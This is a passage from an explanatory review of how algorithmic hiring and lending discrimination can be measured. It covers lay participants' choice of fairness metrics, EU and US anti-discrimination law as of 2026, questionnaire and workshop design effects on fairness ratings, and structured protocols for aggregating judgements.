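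In the child-welfare study, by contrast, people mostly gave the same answer for every characteristic. Cheng and colleagues asked for a yes or no on each of three rules, which gave participants less opportunity to distinguish between characteristics. People may also draw finer distinctions about loans than about children at risk.

Most of the custom metrics combined existing ones, for example equal opportunity with counterfactual fairness. The program could not calculate them, so a researcher wrote down each participant's description. Someone would still have to turn these descriptions into formulas and decide what happens when the parts of a metric conflict.

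Luo and colleagues listened to participants think aloud and report that all of them understood the metrics. At least one participant's reasoning casts doubt on this. She combined consistency with counterfactual fairness and expected that achieving one would achieve the other. But a model that ignores gender passes the counterfactual test for gender completely and can still be inconsistent, approving one applicant and rejecting a nearly identical one just below the cut-off. Nine participants said that understanding the metrics took considerable time and effort, even though 25 of the 26 had a degree. A less educated group might well find the task harder.

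### Writing new criteria

Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, went furthest towards letting people write the metric. They asked 18 people what fairness meant to them, showed them the eight metrics and then helped them turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could check. The four modules in their program let participants apply an existing metric to groups they defined, combine several metrics, build a new outcome metric from probabilities, or set rules for how the model used each characteristic.

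The participants created 47 criteria, between one and five each:

| Type of criterion | Criteria | People |
|---|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 | 8 |
| A combination of existing metrics | 8 | 6 |
| A new outcome metric | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about how the model uses characteristics | 18 | 12 |

Even participants who used an existing metric often applied it to characteristics that the law does not protect. This was true of 13 of the 15 criteria of this type, and one participant, for example, wanted equal opportunity for unskilled workers. All eight combinations used "and", so a model had to pass every part. Nobody had chosen demographic parity in the previous study, but some participants used it here. The most common combination was demographic parity with counterfactual fairness, which two people used in three criteria.

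Three of the six new outcome metrics compared groups under extra conditions. One required that, among applicants with bad credit and short loans, foreign workers have the same chance of approval as other workers. The other three metrics used the share of all creditworthy applicants whom the model wrongly rejects. A bank may have good reason to reduce that share, but it does not measure discrimination because it does not compare groups.

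The largest category of criteria concerned the decision process, specifically how the model uses characteristics. Ten of these 18 criteria excluded some characteristics altogether, and the others controlled how much weight each characteristic received. For example, one participant required that credit history count most, that savings also count, and that gender and age have no weight. Many people therefore wanted criteria that none of the eight metrics was designed to express.

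Participants could not do all of this alone. The program could not express criteria that excluded a characteristic or criteria based on overall errors, which by the study's counts made up 13 of the 47. For these, participants explained or sketched what they wanted, researchers structured it and wrote the code, and participants reviewed the result. The researchers also made decisions that affected the scores. They scored a set of process rules by the percentage that the model obeyed, so breaking a rule about gender lowered the score no more than breaking one about telephones. When a participant defined a group that the data did not contain, the researchers generated artificial applicants to fill it.

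Direct choice therefore still relied on an intermediary, but it gave participants a written criterion that they could check against their intentions. They seem to have been able to do so, since they averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a ten-question test of the concepts. However, 11 of the 18 held master's degrees, and all of them had a researcher on hand.

### Does explaining the metrics steer the choice?

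People who learn about metrics from a researcher's program choose from a list that the researcher wrote. In *I think this is fair*, the program listed the strengths and limitations of each metric. The screen for conditional statistical parity even included a first-person argument for it, describing it as a definition that "best aligns with my ideal definition of fairness". A participant who then chose this metric may have been agreeing with that argument.

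Luo and colleagues reply that the descriptions made choosing easier and drew on feedback from lay people in earlier studies. They add that the researcher in the room explained only the procedure and the software, and gave no opinion about fairness. Neither point fully answers the objection, because feedback from earlier participants can pass on their preferences to later ones, and a persuasive description can still sway participants when the researcher is neutral.

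The study of new criteria had a better safeguard, because participants described fairness in their own words before they saw any metric. The researchers also told them that the metrics were examples and should not change their original ideas. Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, conducted 40 interviews about a Danish recruitment agency's software. They also asked job seekers, companies, recruiters and other agency staff what fairness in hiring meant to them before giving their own definition.

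This order protects the first answer but not later ones. In the study of new criteria, participants wrote their criteria after seeing the metrics, and 23 of the 47 used existing metrics alone or in combination. Luo and colleagues say that pilot feedback suggested no influence, but people often cannot tell what has influenced them. A proper test would give different descriptions to randomly chosen groups and compare their choices. None of the three German Credit studies did this.

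When the program included a module for process rules, two-thirds of participants wrote one. The previous study was about outcomes, and its researchers had set aside views about process. This difference is suggestive, but the participants and tasks also differed, so the program may not be the whole explanation.

Fitting a measure to ratings doesn't avoid the problem, because the organiser still chooses which cases to show and how to present them. A critic can read a description of a metric and point to a slanted sentence, but will find it harder to see how a slanted selection of cases has changed the weights in a formula.

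### What a fitted measure would need

Luo's participants mostly wanted to know things that prule and cv leave out. Someone who believes in conditional statistical parity might rate lender A at 0 and lender B at 0.4, but a measure fitted to prule and cv must give both the same score. Adding the average gap within each type of job (0 for lender A and 0.2 for lender B) would solve this, as long as the questionnaire shows the applicants' jobs.

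Counterfactual fairness is harder to include, because a list of past decisions does not show what would have happened to an applicant if their gender had been different. The organiser would have to run the model on altered applications and show raters the results. A bank can easily do this with its own software, but it is impossible when human managers made the decisions years ago.

There is little point in fitting the process rules, because whether a model uses gender is a matter of fact and does not need to be estimated from ratings. An organiser could let stakeholders write such rules explicitly and fit a measure only to their judgements of outcomes. That would keep the advantage of direct choice where people know exactly what they want, and use ratings for the rest.

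Since most people switched metrics between characteristics, a measure fitted to ratings about gender may not work for age, and the organiser may need a separate set of ratings for each characteristic. A weighted sum also doesn't fit the preference for "and" well. Suppose a stakeholder wants each of two gaps to be at most 0.1. Gaps of 0.19 and 0.01 have the same average as two gaps of 0.1, but they fail her test. Using the larger gap as an input would represent her view better.

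All this assumes that people rate outcomes in line with the metrics they choose. A supporter of conditional statistical parity might still call lender A discriminatory after seeing that it approved 65 men and only 45 women. Cheng and colleagues came closest to testing this assumption, because their participants judged both rules and cases. One participant gave priority to the younger child in a pair, and later rejected equal rates across ages for the same reason. But those cases were pairs of children, whereas a fitted measure needs ratings of whole sets of decisions.

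## The case for leaving the definition to law and experts

Whether people rate cases or choose a metric, the definition of discrimination depends on who takes part. Suppose every member of a panel at the hiring firm rated the list of ten men and three women at 0. A measure fitted to those ratings would also score the list at 0. A rejected woman could still sue, and the judge would apply the law regardless of the panel's ratings. People who want to leave the definition to law and experts approve of this. They think a panel can report its members' reactions to an outcome but has no authority to decide what the firm owed the applicant.

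Lawyers also use the word "discrimination" differently, to mean a legal finding. A difference between groups is often only the start of a case.

### What the law forbids

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, reviewed how courts have applied the EU's bans on direct and indirect discrimination. In *Feryn*, the European Court of Justice found direct discrimination because a job advertisement indicated that the employer would not hire immigrants. The finding did not require proof that the advertisement had kept a particular person from getting a job. In *Schnorbus*, a case of indirect discrimination, the Court held that a German rule favouring job applicants who had done military service self-evidently disadvantaged women, because only men had to serve. Once a claimant has shown such a disadvantage, the defendant can still justify the rule.

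US law has a similar pair of concepts, although Wachter and colleagues warn that the two systems are not equivalent. Disparate treatment is intentional, such as when an employer rejects an applicant because she is a woman. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral employment practice disproportionately harms a protected group, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green explains in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. One example is a criminal-background check that excludes a larger share of Black applicants than white applicants.

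A screening program that marks women down for being women falls under direct discrimination or disparate treatment. A program that ignores sex but selects 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women falls, if anywhere, under indirect discrimination or disparate impact. A fitted measure that uses only selection rates gives both programs the same result if their selection rates are the same.

### Protecting minorities from prevailing opinion

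Anti-discrimination law exists partly because majorities can be comfortable treating a minority badly. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic*, the European Court of Human Rights considered tests used to place children in special schools. Roma made up about 2 per cent of the population but between 50 and 90 per cent of some classes. Wachter and colleagues cite it as a case where the court accepted a lower threshold of disparity because the affected group was a minority.

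Suppose an organiser had asked 50 randomly chosen members of the public to rate those school placements. On average the panel would include one Roma member, and there is a 36 per cent chance that it would include none. If the other members thought that Roma children belonged in special schools, they would give the placements low ratings for discrimination, and the fitted measure would reproduce those ratings. The fit deviations would be small, so the measure would pass the check that stakeholders use to approve it. Collecting more labels from the same public or using a better model would only make the measure reproduce the prejudice more accurately.

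A Roma child's claim to equal schooling should not depend on whether an organiser thinks to invite her parents, so the argument applies even to a well-chosen panel. The organiser could fill half the panel with Roma parents instead of recruiting at random, but averaging the answers could still override their judgements.

Gaps in the law weaken this argument. The EU directive on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation covers employment but not access to goods and services. It therefore does not apply to the case in the MAMMOth survey where a bank refused a man a loan because of his age, though many member states go further than EU law requires. A panel can object to treatment that lawmakers overlooked. An organiser could address both concerns by treating the law as a minimum, so that stakeholders' ratings could add protections but not remove them.

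### A rule that people can know in advance

People judged by a system also have a claim to know the standard beforehand. An applicant cannot rely on a standard that appears only after an organiser has collected ratings, and a firm cannot design its software to meet one. Two branches of the same bank might also consult different panels, and the same pair of approval rates would then score 0.4 in one town and 0.1 in the next.

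This argument assumes that the law supplies a clearer standard, but Wachter and colleagues show that EU law rarely gives one in numbers. The directives contain no general threshold, and the European Court of Justice tends to use phrases such as "considerably more" or "far more" women than men. In *Moreno*, however, the Court found discrimination where 80 per cent of the people affected were women, and in two cases about part-time workers the figures were 87 and 87.9 per cent. In *Nolte*, an Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought that 60 per cent would probably be too low. A smaller disparity may be enough if it has persisted for a long time.

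These figures give the share of women among the people a rule affects, not the rate at which women are selected, so they depend on how many women there were to begin with. At the hiring firm, women are 7 of the 17 people rejected, or 41 per cent. If the firm had rejected all ten women and still selected ten of the 20 men, women would be 10 of the 20 people rejected, or only 50 per cent. An engineer who simply wrote the 80 per cent figure into a monitoring program would let that firm pass. A judge could look at other evidence, and the Court has elsewhere compared the percentages of men and women who can satisfy a requirement.

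Wachter and colleagues regard the courts' flexibility as deliberate and valuable, because the seriousness of a disparity depends on the harm, the group and the country's history. They therefore think nobody can automate fairness under EU law. Developers who set a fixed threshold in code take over a decision that belongs to judges. The same objection applies to a fitted measure, because its weights stay the same whatever the facts of the case.

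A fitted measure could, however, give better advance notice than case law, provided that the organiser fixes and publishes it before the system runs. Most of what people can know about the law in advance is its procedure. A claimant must show a harm that falls significantly on a protected group and is disproportionate compared with others in a similar situation. The other side then has to answer. This procedure gives a rejected applicant much more to argue with than a score of 0.32 does.

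### When people miss discrimination or see it where a court does not

People may never learn that a system has disadvantaged them, or who was treated better. Wachter and colleagues point out that a prejudiced manager often gives some signal, such as a remark, whereas software works at a scale and complexity that its victims cannot observe.

People can also feel discriminated against where a court finds no unlawful discrimination. In *Maniero*, a German foundation offered scholarships only to people who had passed the German state law examination. A man with a foreign law degree alleged ethnic discrimination, but the European Court of Justice saw no evidence that the requirement affected one ethnic group more than another. In *Jyske Finans*, a Danish lender required extra identification from some car loan applicants born abroad. The Court rejected the discrimination claim because a person's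 country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnicity.

These rulings do not prove that the claimants misperceived anything, because courts differ. The Swedish Labour Court accepted that a Swedish-language requirement could put people who are not Swedish at a disadvantage, without asking for a comparison between particular ethnic groups. It then ruled for the employer because the job justified the requirement.

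A questionnaire of reference cases partly solves the problem of unnoticed discrimination, because a rejected applicant sees only her own result, whereas a rater sees all 30 applicants and can compare the men with the women. But raters don't see the employer's reasons, so they can't tell a gap that a court would accept from one that it would condemn. This matters little while the labels record only a degree of discrimination, but it becomes a serious problem if someone later uses the score as a verdict.

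### Judges also reason from cases

A judge, like a panel, must decide whom to compare with whom, so the two differ less than they first appear to. Wachter and colleagues give the example of Amazon, which was accused of using a biased hiring algorithm. A court could consider everyone whom a job advertisement might reach, only the people who applied, or only the qualified applicants. The manager and the applicant at the hiring firm disagree about much the same thing.

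Which figures a court accepts depends on whom the challenged rule covers. The European Court of Justice rejected figures on part-time work in Berlin because the rule applied to all of Germany, while a German court accepted figures for Bavaria because the rule covered only civil servants there. Statistics are also only one kind of admissible evidence, alongside common-sense assessment, circumstantial evidence and, more controversially, staged applications. A judge, like a rater, may therefore recognise discrimination without a formula, but the judge also hears both sides and can consider facts that a table of outcomes omits.

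Wachter and colleagues still think experts should measure discrimination, but they worry that flexibility can turn into "runaway subjectivity", with firms free to pick whichever metric makes them look best. They propose that everyone report the same baseline statistic, conditional demographic disparity, and leave its interpretation to the court. Demographic disparity is a group's share of the people rejected minus its share of the people accepted. The conditional version calculates this separately for sets of people who are alike in some relevant way, then averages the results.

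Lenders A and B from the earlier example show the difference. Each approves 65 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so women are 61 per cent of the people each lender rejects and 41 per cent of those it approves, a disparity of 0.20. Comparing applicants within each type of job gives a disparity of 0 at lender A and about 0.22 at lender B. The statistic does not determine whether type of job is a proper basis for comparison, or how large a disparity is unlawful, but it would make a good candidate measure.

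### The law in late 2026

If the law sets the definition of discrimination, governments can change it. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, announced that September that it would end investigations based solely on disparate impact, according to a critical letter from Representative Scott, a Democrat.

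In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations it funds. These rules implement Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour and national origin. In *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (Federal Register, 2025), the department argued that the statute forbids only intentional discrimination, and that fear of liability pushes organisations to treat racial groups differently to balance their results. The Transportation Department made a matching change, which the Federal Register published in June 2026. The health department did so in July, as the trade association LeadingAge reports in *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

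Employment falls under Title VII of the same Act. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that Title VII forbids only practices whose effects point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It treats aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores as presumptively job-related. The Justice Department added that claimants must prove that a specific practice caused the unequal outcomes and identify an alternative that works equally well for the employer and produces less inequality.

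The opinion did not change the statute. It is advice to the executive branch and does not bind the courts, as the law firm Jackson Walker explains in *Disparate Impact Under Fire*. People can still bring private and state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Former equal-employment officials argue that the new standard contradicts Title VII and Supreme Court precedent, as the law firm Husch Blackwell reports in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

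The EEOC also plans to rescind its guidelines on employee selection, which include the four-fifths rule and tell employers how to show that a test with unequal results is related to the job. The National Law Review reported in July that the agency expected to act in November 2026, effective January 2027. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

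These changes weaken the claim that legal definitions are independent of prevailing opinion. A new administration sharply narrowed federal enforcement in little more than a year, without any amendment to the Civil Rights Act. Its supporters would answer that the new policy protects individuals from decisions based on race, which is also a purpose of anti-discrimination law. Their dispute with critics resembles the one between people who prefer different metrics. But rewriting a statute or overturning a precedent is harder than convening a new panel, and claimants can still rely on existing statutes and precedents in court.

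The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes software for hiring and for assessing creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to lead to discrimination prohibited under EU law, and take appropriate measures against them. The Act sets no metric or threshold for this, so developers still have to consult the flexible case law that Wachter and colleagues describe. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for hiring and credit systems.

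### FAIRBRIDGE as a middle course

Experts could also turn legal and social requirements into questions that an organisation has to answer about its own software. In *AI-fairness*, Ciatto, Matteini and colleagues propose such a system, called FAIRBRIDGE. People answering its questionnaire do not rate outcomes, unlike those answering the one used to fit a measure.

Specialists in law, sociology, statistics and computer science write the questionnaire together. The lawyers go through legislation article by article and turn each requirement into questions and actions. The sociologists use surveys, focus groups and participatory experiments to learn what people at risk of discrimination need. Technical experts then suggest ways to measure these requirements, and may change the questions or add new ones. The questionnaire branches, so each answer determines what comes next. The experts can revise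 it whenever the law or the social context changes.

The managers responsible for a system answer the questions. Its developers support them with scripts that compute statistics and mark an answer as recommended or discouraged, with a reason. Ciatto and colleagues illustrate the process for an organisation that has collected data but not yet trained a model:

1. The manager reports that only data are available.
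2. The manager uploads the dataset.
3. A script lists the characteristics in the data and flags the sensitive ones, and the manager indicates which to consider.
4. The manager chooses a notion of fairness, such as independence (equal selection rates) or separation (equal error rates).
5. A script suggests metrics that suit this notion, and the manager chooses among them.
6. The software calculates the metrics for each sensitive characteristic, and the manager decides which biases to correct.

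Further questions would cover how to correct the data and train the model. Ciatto and colleagues call this illustration simplified and incomplete. They do not report that any real organisation has used it, and they leave full implementation to future work. They also do not claim that an organisation that answers the questions will comply with the law.

The steps give the manager more power than "middle course" suggests. Experts write the list of options, but the manager chooses from it, and the people whom the system will judge contribute mainly through the sociologists' research. At the hiring firm, the manager could choose equal opportunity and see a gap of zero, and the applicant who distrusts the count of qualified women would have no say in that choice. The manager could therefore still make the flattering choices that worry Wachter and colleagues, although an auditor could at least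 inspect the recorded answers. Experts could reduce the problem by offering a measure fitted to applicants' ratings as one of the options, or by requiring the manager to report it next to the chosen metric.

### Using a fitted measure in a legal setting

A court could consider a fitted measure as evidence. Wachter and colleagues quote the European Court of Justice as saying that claimants may establish indirect discrimination "by any means", and national judges decide which statistics are relevant. The scored outcomes would have to cover the people whom the disputed rule affects. Even then, the score would probably carry less weight than the selection rates behind it, because the other side could convene its own panel and produce a different score. An Advocate General has already warned of a "battle of numbers" over ordinary statistics. In a US case, a claimant might use the measure to show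 that an alternative hiring test produces less discrimination. On the Justice Department's reading, she would also have to show that the test works equally well for the employer, which a measure of discrimination cannot show.

The measure is better suited to internal monitoring, because nobody has to accept it as a statement of law. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, in *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*, advises employers to keep documenting the business necessity of their hiring practices, since private plaintiffs can still bring claims. A firm could use a high score to decide which practice to examine first.

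US firms now get mixed signals about such checks. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the June opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. In *U.S. DOJ Rescinds Disparate-Impact Rule*, the law firm Pillsbury finds the December rule in tension with the attorney general's advice, five months earlier, that recipients of federal funds evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. A firm also has to be careful how it responds to a score. It can drop a test that does not predict performance, but if it selects two more women because they are women, the men they displaced may claim disparate treatment.

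A low score could not be a defence by itself. Under EU law, an employer who faces a well-supported claim has to justify the disputed rule or refute the claim, and a panel's opinion that the gap is small does not explain why the employer needs the rule. Even on the Office of Legal Counsel's lenient reading of US law, an employer who relies on business necessity must show that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the fitted measure contains no information about whether it does.

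Relying on official guidance can give a firm a defence, but only while the guidance is in force. US employers could once answer some discrimination claims by showing that they had relied in good faith on the EEOC's 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that they lost this defence when the agency rescinded the guidelines with effect from 6 July 2026. Unlike those guidelines, a measure that a firm fits to its own panel's ratings never has official standing.

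## How workshops and questionnaires shape the answers

A panel's ratings don't need official standing to be useful to a firm, but they do need to reflect what the raters think. Suppose an applicant rates a list at 0.4, but would have rated it at 0.1 if the organiser had shown her the lists in a different order. A measure fitted to her answers then reproduces the effect of that order. People who want to fit a measure assume that raters already hold a judgement, which a good question brings out. A sceptic could reply that hardly anyone has an opinion about a table of selection rates until asked, and that people then put together an answer from cues in the question.

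### Asking the same question twice

The sceptic's view is easy to test by asking people the same question again. The best evidence concerns a different moral problem, who should receive a donated kidney. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight listed characteristics, including years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs, and six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients and characteristics rearranged so that people would not recognise them. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair.

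In a smaller study by some of the same researchers, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) questioned 52 people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on three pairs where nearly everybody agreed, but departed from it 12 to 14 per cent of the time on three pairs that divided the participants. Someone who departs from her usual answer 13 per cent of the time will contradict herself in about 23 per cent of cases if asked twice (2 × 0.13 × 0.87). Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

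Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people change their answers. Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. They also changed their answers more often when the two patients were nearly equal by their own priorities, which a model estimated from their other answers. People apparently do hold a judgement, but it doesn't decide between patients they rate almost equally.

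If ratings of discrimination behave the same way, raters will be consistent about a firm that hires only men and much less consistent about one that selects 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, but the firm needs a measure mainly for cases like the second. The comparison is loose, because a choice between patients either stays the same or reverses, whereas a rating can change slightly, for example from 0.4 to 0.45.

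Inconsistent answers also make people harder to model. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's choices and tested it on choices not used in training. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and apparent priorities both shifted than for those who were steady in both.

Repeated ratings would help an organiser interpret a fit deviation. In the earlier worked example, the fitted measure missed one label by 8 points. Suppose that label came from one person whose ratings typically move by 10 points from one week to the next. Both ratings contain noise, so the typical error in each is about 10/√2, or 7 points. Even a perfect measure of her opinion would often miss her label by 8 points or more. If her ratings typically move by only 2 points, the same deviation suggests that the measure leaves something out.

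Many of the steadier participants in Keswani and colleagues' study relied on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, so that an organiser should trust their early answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better. An organiser cannot tell which from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also collecting people's reasons.

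### What the questionnaire shows

People's ratings of fairness also depend on the facts they are given. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants rated the fairness of three options after learning how accurate predictions were for two racial groups. When accuracy was equal for both groups, they rated the third option below the other two. When accuracy differed by 10 per cent and the third option matched that difference, it got the highest average rating, although its lead over one of the others was only marginally significant. The absolute level of accuracy had little effect on the ratings.

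This sensitivity may be reasonable, because a difference between the groups can be a good reason to change one's mind. But it gives the organiser a lot of influence. The manager at the hiring firm judged 12 men and 4 women to be qualified. The list with three women will probably get lower ratings if the questionnaire includes those numbers than if it omits them. Neither version is neutral, because the applicant distrusts the count and the manager thinks the selection makes no sense without it. The organiser can at least measure the effect by giving each version to a random half of a pilot group.

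A general statement about injustice may influence answers less than specific facts do. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), the experimenters told some participants that hiring decisions are unjust to marginalised groups. Those participants rated hiring procedures as slightly less fair, but their ratings of outcomes, personal treatment and overall fairness did not detectably change. The statement explained about 1 per cent of the variation in the one rating it affected. Even that result may be due to chance. If the statement had no effect and the four ratings were independent, there would still be a 19 per cent chance that at least one would pass the usual significance test. But most people already have a view of hiring, and their ratings of an unfamiliar table could be easier to sway.

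The ends of the scale need to be defined as carefully as the cases. One rater may reserve a score of 1 for a firm that shuts women out on purpose, while another gives 1 to any firm that hires no women. They might then rate the same list at 0.2 and 0.4 even though they think it equally discriminatory. An organiser can make the raters' scores comparable by defining 0 as equal selection rates and 1 as a firm that selects every man and no woman.

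The organiser's definition of the top of the scale also fixes part of the result. In the extreme case, 1 − prule and cv both equal 1, so a weighted sum of the two gives a score of 1 only if the weights add up to 1. The raters' answers can then determine only how much of that total goes to each measure. Raters should therefore have a chance to object to the definition before they use it.

The order of the cases could matter too. A gap of 20 percentage points may look worse after ten nearly equal lists than after ten lists with no women. Researchers usually shuffle the order for each person, which stops any one sequence from dominating the average but leaves the effect in each person's answers. Shuffling also lets an organiser check for the effect by comparing the ratings a list receives early in the session with those it receives late.

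### What earlier surveys found behind the disagreement

Two older surveys looked for the reasons behind people's judgements. Both asked whether it is fair for a program to use a certain kind of information, and neither asked anyone to rate outcomes for two groups. In 2017, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, questioned 576 Americans about COMPAS, the program that scores defendants, and its use in bail decisions. Respondents judged ten kinds of information, such as current charges and friends' criminal records. They also rated each kind on eight properties:

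- whether it is reliable
- whether it is relevant
- whether it is private
- whether the defendant can change it by choice
- whether it can cause the defendant to breach bail
- whether using it can cause a vicious cycle
- whether using it can harm groups that the law protects
- whether belonging to such a group can cause it

Respondents often disagreed about what was fair. Among crowd workers, 95 per cent accepted the use of current charges, but they split 46 to 44 on personality, with the rest neutral. Yet a simple model could predict from a person's eight ratings whether they would call the use of the information fair. It was right for 88 per cent of the crowd workers' answers, whereas always guessing "fair" would have been right for 57 per cent. The model was right 87 per cent of the time for a sample that resembled the US population.

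Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason in much the same way from the properties of a kind of information to a verdict, and disagree mostly about which properties it has. Participants disagreed most about cause and effect, especially whether the information could harm protected groups or result from belonging to one.

This accuracy is some evidence of a common rule behind people's ratings, but it would not carry over to a fitted measure, because the model's inputs were each respondent's own opinions about the properties, whereas prule and cv are the same for everyone who looks at a list, whatever they believe about who was qualified. The model was also weakest in the middle of the scale, where it misclassified about a third of the neutral or slightly unfair ratings, compared with 1 per cent of those at the fair end.

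Albach's (2021) University of Alberta thesis, *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, extended the survey to 2,157 crowd workers and six kinds of decision: bail, child protection, hospital care, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. People again disagreed widely, and their ratings of the properties again predicted their verdicts, with 82 per cent accuracy overall. A model trained on one kind of decision was still about 80 per cent accurate on the others.

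Relevance alone often predicted the verdicts as well as all eight properties together. Albach suspected that some respondents had called information relevant because it would make decisions more accurate, and others simply because they thought it fair to use. In a new survey of 585 people, a statement about accuracy replaced the one about relevance. Predictions from the full set of properties became worse for every kind of decision except hospital care, so some people had probably used "relevant" to mean "fair". But the new statement was still the best single predictor in most cases. Albach concludes that people disagree about fairness largely because they disagree about which information makes decisions more accurate.

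In a questionnaire about hiring, one rater may take "discriminatory" to mean any gap between groups, and another only a gap that the employer cannot justify. Pre-testing can catch such misunderstandings. Before their survey, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had five people of varied backgrounds think aloud while answering, and revised the questions until no new problems came up. They also ran a version without the fairness question, and the ratings of the properties barely differed, so asking about fairness had not noticeably affected the other answers.

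Other changes of wording may not affect the answers. In one of Albach's pilots, some participants read that a "machine learning" program made the decisions, and others read a description that mentioned no computers. The two groups' fairness ratings did not differ significantly. Albach concludes that the wording had no effect, but a pilot with 50 participants could have detected only a large effect.

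### When the raters have something to gain

People may also judge a system less harshly if it favours them. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) reviews earlier research and finds mixed evidence. People tend to justify an unequal distribution when they benefit from it, but voters have preferred presidents who would treat different groups equally, regardless of their own group. In one experiment, participants gave 75 per cent of a resource to their group when the decision was public and 30 per cent when it was private. Private ratings protect people from pressure, but they may also make it easier to be selfish.

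The evidence on algorithms is mixed too. Albach cites a study in which women were less willing than men to let a course-recommendation program use gender if it would then recommend fewer science courses to women. But *Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 90 crowd workers about what a program that predicts reoffending should use, in which participants' own sex, race and age had no significant effect on their votes about those characteristics. The participants were not defendants, however, and 70 of the 90 were white, so the test for race was weak.

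An organiser could measure how self-interest affects ratings by randomly assigning raters a favourable or unfavourable outcome. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes an experiment that did this with 579 crowd workers. The experimenters told each worker, at random, that an algorithm had passed or failed them for a desirable qualification, and showed them error rates that were either similar or very different across groups. At the hiring firm, the organiser could ask each rater to imagine being a particular applicant, selected or rejected at random, and compare the ratings given under each outcome.

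A real applicant's higher rating is harder to interpret, because she may want the job or may have noticed something the manager overlooked. Discounting her answers as self-interested would discard the knowledge the organiser invited her to contribute.

### What lay people added in the MAMMOth workshops

Workshops can contribute more than numbers, as the MAMMOth project shows. Alongside the project's survey and six workshops, Gibin and colleagues interviewed 29 experts, mostly social scientists and computer scientists. Experts from both fields thought that fairness depends on context and that stakeholders should take part in building a system. They disagreed on whether a formula can capture fairness. Some pointed out that an unbiased system can still be unfair if its purpose is unfair, and gave facial recognition as an example. A rater who objects to screening software as such cannot express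 that objection on a scale from 0 to 1.

Gibin and colleagues compared the concerns of the different groups and found that only lay people had asked for flexibility, which suggests that a panel of experts would have left it out. Lay people did not mention robustness, meaning a system's ability to cope with unexpected conditions. Similarly, an interviewee who had run workshops on lending said that lenders wanted the software to be systematic, while customers wanted it to consider their personal circumstances.

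Respondents' own backgrounds influenced some of their comments. One felt comfortable with AI decisions "because I am an educated white young male", while a migrant expected to be rated lower than an otherwise identical person.

How the project presented its material may also have influenced people. The training session before the workshops included real examples of AI reproducing discrimination, and participants then voiced concern about discrimination. Survey respondents found the failed identity check the most unfair situation. Gibin and colleagues add in their summary of it that AI systems often fail to identify Black women. If respondents read this too, they knew of a pattern in that case and may not have known of one in the others. Gibin and colleagues acknowledge that their own concern with inequality guided their choice of methods.

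Their main conclusion is that fairer systems require a shift in decision-making power, both between computer science and other disciplines and between experts and lay people, because negotiations otherwise favour those who already have influence. They cite a scale with four degrees of participation. In consultation, stakeholders help to improve the user's experience; in inclusion, designers build in stakeholders' values; in collaboration, stakeholders decide on features; and in ownership, they also decide what the system is for.

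On this scale, fitting a measure to ratings is a form of inclusion. The raters supply the numbers, but somebody else chooses the cases, the wording and the ends of the rating scale. The process would be closer to collaboration if raters could add their own cases and reject slanted questions.

### Rating, discussing and rating again

Organisers who want people to learn from each other without merely giving in to each other can use a structured protocol. One example is IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

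1. A facilitator gives everyone the same question and background material.
2. Each person looks into the question and privately writes down a best estimate, with a lowest and a highest plausible value.
3. The facilitator shows the group all the estimates without names, and members discuss why they differ.
4. Each person privately writes a second estimate, and nobody has to agree with anyone else.
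5. The facilitator combines the second estimates, usually by averaging them.

The older Delphi method follows a similar pattern, but participants usually never meet. They exchange anonymous estimates and comments over several rounds.

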